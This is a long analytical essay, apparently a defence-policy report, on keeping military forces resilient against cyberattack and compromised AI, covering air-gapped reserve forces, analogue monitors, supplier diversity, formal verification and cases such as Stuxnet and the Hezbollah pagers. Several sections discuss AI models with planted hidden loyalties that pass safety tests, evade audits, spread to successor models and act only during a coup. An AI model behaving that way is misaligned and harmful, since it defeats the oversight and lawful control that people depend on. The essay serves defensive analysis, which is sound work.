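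An enemy can also concentrate its effort on a small force, so the Board wanted to keep improving the security of the ordinary forces. Their size and variety would provide a fallback if the Thin Line failed, and an enemy would have to spread its effort across more targets. The Board didn't expect the ordinary forces to escape serious disruption in a war with Russia or China. It set a stricter standard for North Korea and Iran, which should not be able to affect American operations significantly.

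The Board proposed a permanent red team to find weaknesses. It would sit under the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The team would imitate Russian and Chinese attackers, including their use of insiders and tampered parts, and would be independent of the units it tested. The Board also wanted the commander of nuclear forces to report each year how confident he was that those forces would withstand a cyberattack.

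Congress acted on part of this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018. It told the Pentagon to plan a Strategic Cybersecurity Program much like the proposed red team. It also required a yearly assessment of the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control, which was part of what the Board had wanted assessed.

These measures test important systems but don't reserve any bombers or submarines. The Board had assigned much of that work to the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, whose office Congress had already decided to split in two from February 2018. The study's co-chairman, James Miller, told senators that making the main strike systems work after the most advanced cyberattack was "not a simple task", according to Federal News Network.

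If the Pentagon has since set particular aircraft aside, it has good reason to keep their tail numbers secret. But complete secrecy would defeat part of the purpose. The Board wanted potential enemies to believe that these forces would survive, because otherwise the forces wouldn't deter them.

### Simpler systems with an outside check

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who also briefed the 2017 task force, focused more on designing individual systems than on choosing units. *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014), a CNAS report, argued that the features that make digital technology useful also make it insecure. If a system easily accepts new instructions, it will also accept an intruder's, and attackers can use the same connections that link its users.

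He therefore wanted the United States to give up some of the benefits of computers in its most critical systems, a policy he called "abnegation". ExecutiveGov reports that he thought these systems should have only the digital capability their core mission requires. For example, a computer that only calculates a missile's course doesn't need a web browser or wireless connection, and removing them also removes any flaws they contain.

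The report's executive summary, reproduced in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, also suggests that designers use several different digital systems for the same task and build them to lose performance gradually instead of failing all at once. Designers could also include people or non-digital devices, so that the outcome never depends on computers alone. Danzig (2015), in slides for a talk with the same title, suggested that the government fund a Navy ship with fewer vulnerabilities as a model for other projects.

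Analogue devices are most useful in this scheme as independent monitors. Danzig, quoted by ExecutiveGov, reasons that an analogue monitor stops an attacker from controlling both a system and its owner's view of it. At Natanz, Stuxnet had controlled both the centrifuges and the readings their operators saw.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a similar approach for civilian industry. One of its examples, in IoT World Today's *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, is an analogue vibration sensor that triggers a protective mechanism when a machine receives instructions to damage itself. The sensor would react the same way whether the instructions came from a hacker, a disloyal AI model or a programming mistake, and however they reached the machine.

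A sensor of this kind can detect only physical effects. It can detect a turbine that shakes too much, but not that an AI has put the wrong building on a target list, because the weapon that destroys the building works normally. Checking the list requires a person with information from another source. An officer who compares the list with the same AI's summary of the evidence adds little protection, and the Patriot crews of 2003 showed how readily operators come to trust an automated system.

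The strongest candidates for abnegation are nuclear command systems, which are few and need to carry only short messages. Eric Grosse, a former head of security at Google, reached a similar conclusion in *Security at Extreme Scales* (2019). He observed that much of the recent progress in security had come from patching widely used programs and defending networks of millions of machines, but for nuclear command he recommended going back to basics and hardening small systems, even as a joint effort with adversaries.

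Danzig pointed out that each nuclear power benefits when the others are confident they could strike back, since a country that doubts its own weapons may panic and fire first. He wanted the United States, China and Russia to agree to stay out of one another's nuclear command systems. Rivals have no such shared interest in conventional bombers, so a country would have to protect its own without their help.

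### The Get-Home Box

The cheapest proposals leave the force as it is and give each unit a fallback, such as Hagerott's "Get-Home Box", the emergency steering bypass on his ship.

A ship using the box could avoid rocks and reach a port, but the box did nothing for its radar or missiles. The analogue key on Hagerott's Aegis system instead stopped a weapon from firing. A crew with both could shut down a misbehaving computer and still bring the ship home.

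Such a bypass is useful against a wide range of threats, because it works no matter why the electronics have stopped. But the crew have to realise that something is wrong. They will use it at once if the navigation computer goes blank, but may see no reason to if an attacker shifts the ship's displayed position by a few miles. This is why Hagerott also wants sailors to learn celestial navigation. A star sight taken every evening would expose an error of several miles, though not a much smaller one.

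Units also need fallbacks for more than steering if they are to keep fighting. Losey (2023), *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, reports a panel at which Andrew Metrick of CNAS said that American communications would inevitably fail in places during a war with China, and an Army doctrine analyst said that some operations would have to be decentralised. Training for this needs little new equipment, but commanders have to practise making decisions without constant contact with headquarters. It also prepares units for ordinary jamming, so it is useful even if AI compromise never happens.

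### How the options compare

The proposals differ in how much they protect and in what they protect it from.

| Option | Size | Rung of technology | Threats it covers best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected-conventional force, 2013 | Notionally 20 aircraft, plus some submarines and their communications | Programmable computers behind an air gap | Remote attack by hackers or by an AI elsewhere | Parts altered before the military set the aircraft apart |
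| Thin Line, 2017 | Selected bombers, submarines and cyber units, all nuclear forces, and the infrastructure they need | Mostly programmable computers, with some electro-mechanical parts | Remote attack, and some supply-chain tampering | Dependence on civilian power and other supporting systems |
| Simpler systems with outside checks | Any critical system in any unit | Stripped-down digital devices with analogue or human monitors | Sabotage with visible physical effects, whatever its cause | False information that does no physical damage |
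| Manual fallbacks | Potentially every ordinary unit | Muscle, mechanical devices and analogue electronics | Sudden loss of digital systems, whatever its cause | Corruption that the crew don't notice, and little fighting power |

A military could combine these proposals. A protected bomber could carry a simplified computer and a navigator with a sextant. Ordinary ships could keep their steering bypasses, while a few submarines received much stronger protection. The bomber and the submarines would preserve the ability to strike back, and the bypasses would mainly save ships and crews.

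None of the proposals expressly bars AI, because they mostly address the threat from hackers and hostile states. An air gap doesn't stop a secret loyalty, so to guard against one the protected force would need a rule against machine-learned models on board and a similar rule for its mission planners. If its targets normally came from Maven, for example, the planners would have to choose them by other means and practise doing so before an emergency.

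## The case for securing and diversifying digital forces instead

Modern armies use computers for navigation, logistics, intelligence and targeting, and would do all of this more slowly without them. In the Foreign Affairs essay *America's Digital Achilles' Heel*, Lonergan and Schneider (2023) call the wholesale rejection of digital technology in favour of analogue "unrealistic and expensive", though they don't estimate the cost. They concede that no amount of spending can make digital systems completely secure, and that attempts to strengthen them may create new weaknesses.

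Lonergan and Schneider want the military to learn from banks, which depend entirely on computers. Insurers encourage banks to invest in security, and regulators punish lapses, as when Capital One had to pay $80 million over a 2019 data breach. This pressure, they think, has made banks good at anticipating attacks and restoring service. The Pentagon lags far behind. Its old and new computers interact in unexpected ways, and officials don't always know where parts came from.

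The two authors would still judge each system separately. For nuclear weapons, they would seriously consider keeping floppy disks, which they regard as secure because few companies make them and an enemy would struggle to sabotage them. This is debatable because an attacker might need to corrupt only one of the few remaining suppliers. Elsewhere, the digital option may be more resilient. Some cloud systems, for example, keep running when one of their networks fails.

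The military may also be unwilling to pay for analogue forces. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* criticizes fully networked weapons but doubts that the services would maintain "parallel fleets of digital and analog weapons". It expects most of the money to go to autonomous or optionally crewed vehicles. This objection applies more to a complete analogue army than to the Defense Science Board's plan, which would reserve bombers the Air Force already owns.

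### The capability/vulnerability paradox

Schneider (2016), in *Cyber-Enabled Warfare and Deterrence*, describes what she calls the capability/vulnerability paradox, which is also the subject of the 2016 CNAS study. Networks make a military more powerful but also give its enemies something to attack, and this gives both sides a reason to strike first.

Suppose a country's forces have a strength of 10 when their networks work and 3 when they don't, while its rival's forces have a strength of 5. The rival loses if it waits (5 against 10), but wins if it disables the networks first (5 against 3). The stronger country knows this, so in a crisis it may destroy the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. If the stronger country's forces instead had a strength of 8 with their networks and 6 without them, it would win either way, so neither side would gain as much by attacking first.

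CNAS compares the problem to the spread of the combustion engine, which made armed forces stronger but dependent on oil. That dependence contributed to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor after an American embargo threatened its supply. The computer system that manages maintenance for the F-35 fighter creates a similar dependence today. A US Navy red team broke into it undetected, and CNAS warns that such an attack could ground a whole fleet if there were no manual backup.

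In 2016, CNAS thought that no country could have both high capability and low vulnerability with the technology of the time. It preferred a "digitally-enabled" force, which can do without its networks, but accepted that such a force would have to pay for older equipment and paper processes and would have less time for digital training. The paradox therefore gives some support to a hedge, which would raise the 3 in the example. Better security would also raise the 3, and if it worked, it need not lower the 10 by much.

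In later work, Schneider looks for ways to do this with digital equipment. In *The Information Technology Counter-Revolution*, Schneider and Macdonald (2021) favour technology that is cheap, disposable and decentralised, so that no single loss matters much. Her essay *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* applies the paradox to nuclear weapons. After the film *WarGames*, Ronald Reagan ordered the Pentagon's first study of its vulnerability to hackers. Schneider writes in the essay that the threat to American nuclear forces is still unresolved.

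### Several suppliers and several commanders

Forethought proposes letting the military use AI while preventing any one company or person from controlling too much of it. A company that had secretly subverted its own products would then control too few weapons to seize power. Buying drones from three manufacturers doesn't achieve this if all three use the same AI model to design them, because the model could put the same flaw into every design. Forethought therefore wants models from different AI developers to design the weapons and to pilot them.

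The benefit depends on how much force a plotter needs. Suppose each supplier provides an equal share of the weapons and independently has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that most are disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |

If the loyal weapons can stop the disloyal ones, moving from one supplier to three reduces the risk of a takeover from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. But if a third of the weapons is enough for a coup, the same change raises the risk to 14 per cent. Diversity helps only if the loyal part of the force can act quickly, without waiting for orders over a network that the plotters may control.

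Keeping several good suppliers may also be difficult. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading AI developers, and a government might merge the remaining ones for security reasons. If one developer gets far ahead, the military will be tempted to use its models everywhere, and that developer may be the only organisation with the expertise to check them. If several developers were similarly capable, their models could monitor one another.

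Dividing control among officials addresses a different danger, an AI force that obeys its commander even when it should refuse. Forethought suggests two arrangements. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates to use many of them. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could require approval from several people, with more approvals needed for bigger changes of objective. A court could possibly veto unlawful orders as well. The second arrangement would be too slow for missile defence, where crews may have only seconds to act.

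Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that relies on fixed code instead of a trained model, so it would work even if the model misbehaved. But whoever captured the switch could disable the loyal weapons too. The officials who hold it would need to be as hard to corrupt as the commanders it is meant to restrain, and the switch would need better protection than the weapons.

### Searching a model for hidden loyalties

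Dividing control among officials doesn't protect against a model that only pretends to obey them. For this, Forethought proposes an *alignment audit*, an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. Ordinary safety tests can't rule these out, because someone may have trained the model to pass them.

Auditors would therefore examine how the developer made the model as well as how it behaves. Forethought wants them to see the model's internal workings and training data. Ideally they would also see the training code, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to that code, and the logs. Planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces in these records even if the finished model behaves perfectly. Independent auditors would be best, but if a company refuses to give outsiders full access, its own staff could do the deeper checks while outsiders do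 a more limited audit.

Other measures would make a loyalty harder to plant. Different teams could control different stages of development, and several people could review every piece of code. A developer could also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string derived from all its internal numbers, and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If someone later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. This would reveal tampering on the model's way to the military, but not a loyalty planted before the developer took the fingerprint.

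Forethought gives several reasons why audits might fail. A leading developer may have much more capable AI than its auditors and use it to hide what it has done. An AI that helps with the audit may be disloyal. Once a developer's internal models are disloyal, they can pass their disloyalty on to the models they help build, long before the military considers buying one. In April 2025 Forethought judged that deception in existing models was basic and easy to discover. It expected both concealment and detection to improve, but didn't know which would improve faster.

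### Networks that work without the cloud

Many military AI tools run in distant data centres, so troops lose them when an enemy cuts the connection. The US Marine Corps is trying to solve this problem through Project Dynamis, its programme for AI-assisted battle management. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reported in July 2026 that the project would evaluate a product from the company Ditto. The product connects phones, radios and drones directly to one another, for instance by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, so they can share data and run AI tools without a central server.

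A network's survival depends heavily on its structure. Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) describes how Schneider uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks stay connected or break up, to explain the vulnerability of nuclear networks. If every device depends on one server, losing the server disconnects them all. In a large network with random links, a connected core survives random failures until the share of devices still working drops below 1/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per device. With an average of four links, the core survives until about three-quarters of the devices have failed. An enemy who targets the best-connected devices can break the network much sooner.

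The Marines tried a network of this general type in a March 2026 exercise at five sites. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) describes a "self-healing" mesh that linked Marine, Army and special forces units. Sharing rockets' flight paths digitally cut the time needed to keep aircraft clear of them by up to 80 per cent. The Marines also worked on ways for lower-level units to use Maven, the AI targeting platform, when communications are poor.

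It isn't clear how hard these trials were. Defense One found that Marine documents mention "degraded or denied" communications, but could not establish whether any test cut off access to the cloud. An AI model may also perform worse when disconnected. Anthropic has argued against battlefield use of its models partly because they may invent information when data are missing.

Even a mesh that works perfectly offers little protection against a disloyal AI. It was designed to keep AI tools running, so it would keep a corrupted one running too. It could also pass false data from one unit to the next when headquarters could no longer warn them. To guard against subversion, each unit would also need to be able to disconnect from its neighbours and work without the AI.

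### What the halting problem rules out

Hagerott doubts that better software can solve the problem. In *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, he writes that using code to check other code is costly and "some say an impossible task". He cites the halting problem, which he explains as the question of when a computer can stop searching for a virus.

Alan Turing's actual result, from 1936, is that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Similar reasoning rules out a perfect virus detector, which is closer to what Hagerott has in mind.

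But the theorem is about a single method that must give the right answer for every possible program. It's still possible to prove things about a particular program, such as that one that counts down from ten to zero will stop. A checker can also avoid the paradox by having a third answer, "unknown", and a military could refuse to install any program that gets that answer. This would exclude some safe programs, so developers would have to write code that is easy to verify.

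This mistake dates back to at least 2013, when the Weird Things blog post *yes, you there, please step away from the theoretical computer science…* criticised a journalist for claiming that the halting problem made unmanned weapons impossible to secure. Hagerott's claim that checking code is expensive is more defensible, or at least it was when he wrote his essay.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

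*Formal verification* means producing a machine-checked proof that software has a stated property. A person or an AI writes the proof, and a much simpler program checks every step. Checking a proof is routine even when finding it is extremely hard. A sound checker rejects any false proof, so the military doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, even if that was a disloyal AI.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the Pentagon, tried formal verification on drones in the 2010s. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme rebuilt critical software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. The helicopter used seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system) that keeps programs separate from one another. In a 2015 test, a red team that already controlled a less important part of the helicopter's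 computer could not reach the flight controls. Hagerott mentions HACMS as an attempt to protect American drones but doesn't discuss this result.

The difficulty was the labour, since verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how far AI has reduced that labour. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so they don't depend on trusting the program that translated the source code.

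The researchers began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether any of them crash it. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whose number is more than 150 million digits long for inputs of up to 64 megabytes. The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement that no input within the limit would cause a crash, and Claude then had to prove it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and also rule out memory errors and failed internal checks.

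OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No person could read that much, which is why the automatic checker matters. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

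This weakens Hagerott's objection considerably. Attackers often use flaws of this type to break into computers, and a military could now plausibly remove them from many of its programs at once. But it would have to be willing to, and Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists. The three programmes in GAO's 2021 audit that awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements suggest that the Pentagon could be one of those organisations.

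### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the properties written in the specification. A missile's software might be proven never to crash, but the missile could still fly to the wrong city because an attacker had changed the coordinates. Engineers could also require proof that the missile never accepts coordinates without two valid signatures, but they have to think of that property first. If a disloyal AI writes both the specification and the proof, it could leave out the property that matters, and the proof would still pass the checker.

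Proofs also rest on assumptions about the machine. Anthropic's proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. If someone has tampered with the real chip, as the Defense Science Board feared, it may not behave like the model.

Buyers can easily misunderstand what "verified" covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* publicised five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified code. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan replied for Cryspen that developers should explain exactly what they have verified, against which specification and on what assumptions.

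For AI compromise, the biggest gap in verification is the trained model. Engineers can verify the program that runs a model, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to write "loyal to the lawful government" as a mathematical property of those numbers. Engineers could instead put a small verified program between the model and the weapon to block any shot outside a permitted area, or without the required approvals, whatever the model's output. This would prevent a model from simply ignoring some of Forethought's rules about divided control, though the model could still choose the wrong target inside the permitted area.

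### Noticing a compromise in time

A military can replace a supplier, remove a commander's access or restore clean software only after someone has noticed a problem. Hagerott warns of "silent failures", which happen without anyone knowing, and notes that some experts consider them the worst kind. Using several suppliers helps detect some of these. If three models assess the same radar signal and one gives a different answer, operators know which one to examine first. But a model with a secret loyalty could give the same answers as the others for years and differ for the first time during a coup.

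The comparison with banks fails here. A bank that loses money to thieves will normally find the gap when it checks its accounts, and it can suspend business while it investigates. On 8 July 2015, a software fault stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for four hours, and trading then resumed. An air-defence force can't shut down for that long during an attack. *Resilience in American Strategy Is More Important Than Ever* (Lonergan, 2025) emphasises withstanding disruption and quickly restoring key functions, but restoring an AI system requires a clean copy, and every copy will contain the loyalty if the developer planted it during training.

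The earlier budget model gives a rough idea of how good detection would have to be. In that model, the hedge might pay for itself at a 5 per cent chance of total compromise, but not at 1 per cent. If secret loyalties were the only danger, audits that caught four in five would reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the hedge would no longer be worth buying. But auditors can measure their success rate only on loyalties planted as tests, and a capable plotter would avoid the methods that auditors are known to catch.

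## Whether removing software and networks closes the ways in

An analogue unit needs no alignment audit because it contains no AI model. Hagerott goes further and calls humans "all but impervious to cyberattack". But Soviet agents once bugged typewriters, Israeli agents turned pagers into bombs, and malicious code has crossed air gaps on memory sticks. A supporter of a hedge force could accept all this but reply that such attacks are slower, costlier and more local than network attacks, so an enemy might compromise a few typewriters but not disable a whole army overnight.

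### Sixteen typewriters

The Defense Science Board's historical example of a sophisticated attack involved typewriters that ran no software. They were IBM Selectrics, electric machines that print with a rotating ball, at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. Soviet technicians hid bugs in sixteen of them, each inside a metal bar. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a National Security Agency (NSA) history of the operation, explains that sensors in the bar picked up small magnetic changes as the arms that position the ball moved. The bugs sent this information by radio to a nearby listening post, where the Soviets could work out most of the text.

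The Soviets needed about half an hour to bug each typewriter, and they probably did it while Soviet customs held the machines. They also needed an advanced electronics industry, since the bugs contained a type of memory that NSA engineers had never seen. The first bugged typewriter went to Moscow in October 1976. When the NSA found the bugs almost eight years later, in July 1984, the operation had reached sixteen machines. The typewriters still worked normally, and the harm was that the Soviets could read what was typed on them.

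Even a simple machine can take a lot of work to check if nobody knows what to look for. American inspectors examined typewriters at the embassy in 1978, but they X-rayed only the motor and power parts, and the bugs ran on batteries at the time. The NSA began a proper search only after a friendly government had found a different Soviet bug in its own embassy. The agency shipped about 11 tons of equipment home and put about 25 people to work on it, who soon used 10,000 sheets of X-ray film.

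The Soviets banned electric typewriters for classified work and used manual ones instead. But they evidently didn't think a typewriter was safe just because it was mechanical, since they sent the manual ones to their embassies in diplomatic bags and kept them in sealed containers when not in use.

Modern equipment gives an attacker many more places to hide something. In *Defending a New Domain* (2010), William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, warned that outsiders could build hidden switches into the chips the military uses, and said the Pentagon had already found counterfeit hardware in systems it had bought. The Defense Science Board noted in 2013 that American military networks contained more and more foreign-built parts. A field telephone has few parts, and a technician can see what most of them do, so it is at least easier to inspect than a chip with billions of transistors.

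### Five thousand pagers

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, switched to pagers at the start of 2024 after realising that Israel was listening to its mobile phones, according to Reuters' *How Israel's bulky pager fooled Hezbollah*. This is roughly what supporters of low technology recommend. In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, a former agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, calls the pager "a very stupid device" and says there is almost no way to tap it.

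Mossad had built explosives into the pagers. On 17 September 2024 thousands of them blew up across Lebanon within a short time, and booby-trapped walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Reuters reports that the two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400.

The operation required a factory, several shell companies and a licence from a real Taiwanese brand. Mossad also produced advertisements and fake customer testimonials so that a buyer who looked up the product would find something. Work on the pagers began in 2022, and Hezbollah received them in February 2024, so the plan stayed secret for about seven months after delivery. Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. It later noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. The walkie-talkies were an older project. Hezbollah bought more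 than 16,000 of them, and CBS News reports that they lay dormant for ten years.

This is the hardest case for the claim that attacks on simple equipment stay local. It differs from the typewriter case mainly in how the attackers reached the devices. At half an hour each, tampering with 5,000 pagers one by one would have taken 2,500 hours of secret work. Mossad instead became the supplier, and its customer distributed the bombs. The security scholar Thomas Rid, quoted in Press Herald (2024), compared the operation to Crypto AG, a Swiss company that American and German intelligence secretly controlled. It sold rigged communications equipment to dozens of governments.

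Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said the damage was limited because his top commanders carried older pagers and some of the new ones were switched off or still in storage, according to Good Morning America (2024). He had reason to play down his losses, but the explanation is plausible. A group that buys its equipment in several batches over many years is less likely to lose all of it to one corrupt supplier.

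Pagers are also digital rather than analogue. They receive messages over a radio network, and most of the sabotaged ones beeped just before they exploded. A device with no receiver can still contain a bomb or a faulty part, but it would have to go off or fail after a set time or under certain conditions of use. Removing the network therefore doesn't prevent tampering, but an attacker would find it much harder to make thousands of devices fail together on the day a war began.

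### Code that people carry in

Someone carrying updates to an air-gapped computer can unknowingly bring in malicious code. In 2008, malicious code got into the US military's secret and top-secret networks, which had very few links to the public internet. Lynn says it arrived on a flash drive plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and he blames a foreign intelligence service. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, describes one likely way this happened, in which somebody used a drive at an internet café in Afghanistan and then put it into a classified machine.

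If there was an attacker, they needed only a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. Some of the people who cleaned it up doubted that spies had sent it, according to Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. The worm copied itself from drive to computer and back, and spread widely in Iraq and Afghanistan.

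Nobody established when the worm got in. NSA analysts noticed it in October 2008, and removing it took nearly 14 months. The general in charge of Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month.

The separation from the internet seemed to help. The worm kept trying to contact its makers for instructions, but officials found no evidence that it ever got through or that any secrets leaked. This is less reassuring for a weapon than for an archive, because a program designed to break something doesn't need to send anything back.

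Stuxnet was a program of that kind. The attackers infected the computers of contractors, who then carried the code into Iran's Natanz plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) dates the first known version to 2007, and an anti-virus company in Belarus found a later one in 2010, so Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years. It infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world, but its makers wrote it to damage only equipment set up like that at Natanz.

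Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian nuclear programme back two years. Iran could absorb the losses partly because it had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in store, compared with 4,000 in operation. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's valves and sensors and had to test extensively. They also had no way to call off the attack once the code was in the machines.

Natanz is also some evidence for Hagerott's belief that people can notice what screens don't show. The earlier version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the control room while it raised the gas pressure. The later version slowed 164 centrifuges at a time from 63,000 revolutions a minute almost to a halt, then sped them up again. Langner thinks experienced staff would have heard the speed changes if they had taken off their protective headsets. The pressure attack would probably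 have been much harder to hear.

Mechanical controls would have stopped Stuxnet, but the plant could still have been sabotaged in other ways. According to Langner, saboteurs had already supplied the Iranian programme with doctored mechanical and electrical equipment. AI makes digital attacks easier, but it helps less with getting a memory stick or a faulty pump into a guarded building.

### Deceiving the soldiers

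Hagerott is right that nobody can install a program in a soldier. But soldiers act on what they read and hear, and AI systems have become very good at writing and speaking to them.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a human. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

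AI's advantage over the debaters came from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI system that could reach soldiers only through short written messages carried by courier would presumably lose most of this advantage. A telephone would restore some of it, because people talk much faster than they type.

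*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. But it covers older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the newer experiment is a better guide to current systems. Neither study tested soldiers, and changing someone's view of a tax policy is very different from persuading a gun crew to fire on their own capital.

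Soldiers generally obey an order if they believe it comes from their commander, so an attacker may only need to imitate the commander's voice. In October 2026 police said that scammers had used AI to clone a sheriff's voice (Cole 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). Avatier's *Deepfake voice* cites an FBI warning from May 2025 about AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior US officials. A few samples of someone's speech are enough to clone their voice. Each call reaches one person, and the deception tends to last until that person contacts the real official.

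Experiments disagree about how convincing voice clones are, but none suggests that listeners can reliably spot them. In *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026), 1,290 people compared recordings of public figures. When a clone was paired with a genuine recording of the person it imitated, listeners accepted the two as the same speaker 59 per cent of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which the figure was about 80 per cent. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), who heard excerpts from simulated scam calls, did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones.

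Knowing a speaker may not help people much in detecting a clone of that speaker's voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a test in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37 per cent of the time. It also reports that training can improve people's performance.

Suppose an attacker telephones ten battery commanders in the voice of their colonel, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of believing it. On average six obey, but the chance that all ten do is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. If every commander has to ring the colonel back on a known line, and this exposes nine forgeries in ten, the average falls from six to 0.6. A printed list of code words would give similar protection without a second call. These precautions are cheap and need no computers,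 but they protect only against impostors. If the colonel believes a false report from a corrupted AI system and gives an order based on it, every check will confirm that the order is his.

### Fuel, power and transport

An analogue unit still depends on an economy full of networked computers. A towed gun needs a truck, the truck needs diesel, and the pumps at the fuel depot usually need electricity. Lynn points out that the American military coordinates the resupply of its troops partly over unclassified networks linked to the open internet.

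The Moscow embassy had this problem too. While the NSA was replacing the embassy's equipment in 1984, the Soviets cut power to the elevator for what they called preventive maintenance. Maneki writes that staff had to carry most of about ten tons of new equipment in, and the old equipment out, by hand. The Soviets needed only control of the electricity supply to do this, but everybody noticed at once and the harm was limited to one building.

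Computer networks can spread such harm much further. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) counts at least eight American systems that failed between 12 and 17 November. One cause of Microsoft's outage was a software bug that had gone unnoticed since July. The Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide after a flood of network traffic disrupted its ageing equipment. Neither failure required an attacker. A military unit waiting for parts by air would have had to wait no matter what equipment it used.

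Stocks can postpone this dependence. A unit with its own generators and a month's fuel can ignore a power cut for a month if it doesn't move much. But large stocks cost money and give an enemy a target.

### Slower, costlier and more local?

The cases mostly support the claim that these attacks are slow. The pager attack took about two years and the typewriter attack almost eight, whereas two of GAO's testers took control of a weapon system within a day. But only the preparation was slow, and Hezbollah had no more time to react on 17 September than it would have had if somebody had hacked its phones.

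Attacks on simple equipment have also been expensive, though the 2008 worm crossed an air gap at almost no cost. AI will probably make some parts of the work cheaper. A language model could easily write the false testimonials and run the web shops that made the pagers look genuine, but somebody would still have to make and deliver the devices.

How far the harm spreads depends mostly on how the target buys its equipment. The Soviets had to get access to each typewriter, so they reached sixteen, while Mossad needed to win over only one procurement manager to reach thousands of people. A hedge force that placed a single order for new, simple radios with the cheapest bidder would repeat Hezbollah's mistake, however few microchips the radios contained.

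Equipment already in storage is harder to sabotage in bulk. An attacker can no longer tamper at the factory with gun barrels made in 1985, so disabling a thousand of them would require reaching each one. This protection weakens as the unit orders spare parts and ammunition, and the walkie-talkies show that a patient enemy may have tampered with equipment ten years earlier. The protection is strongest against AI, since no AI system in 1985 could have planned such tampering.

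### A howitzer battery from factory to firing

The table follows a notional battery of six towed howitzers, the kind of unit a supporter of analogue forces might choose, from the making of its guns to the moment it fires. It shows how many openings remain in practice. The middle columns compare a common modern method with one that uses no software.

| Step | Where software enters | Method without software | What an attacker could still do |
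|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel and breech | Computer-controlled machine tools | A gun made decades ago | Supply faulty spare parts |
| Shells and propellant | Automated filling plants | Old stock | Spoil a production lot |
| Fuzes | Electronic fuze with fixed logic | Mechanical fuze | Spoil a production lot |
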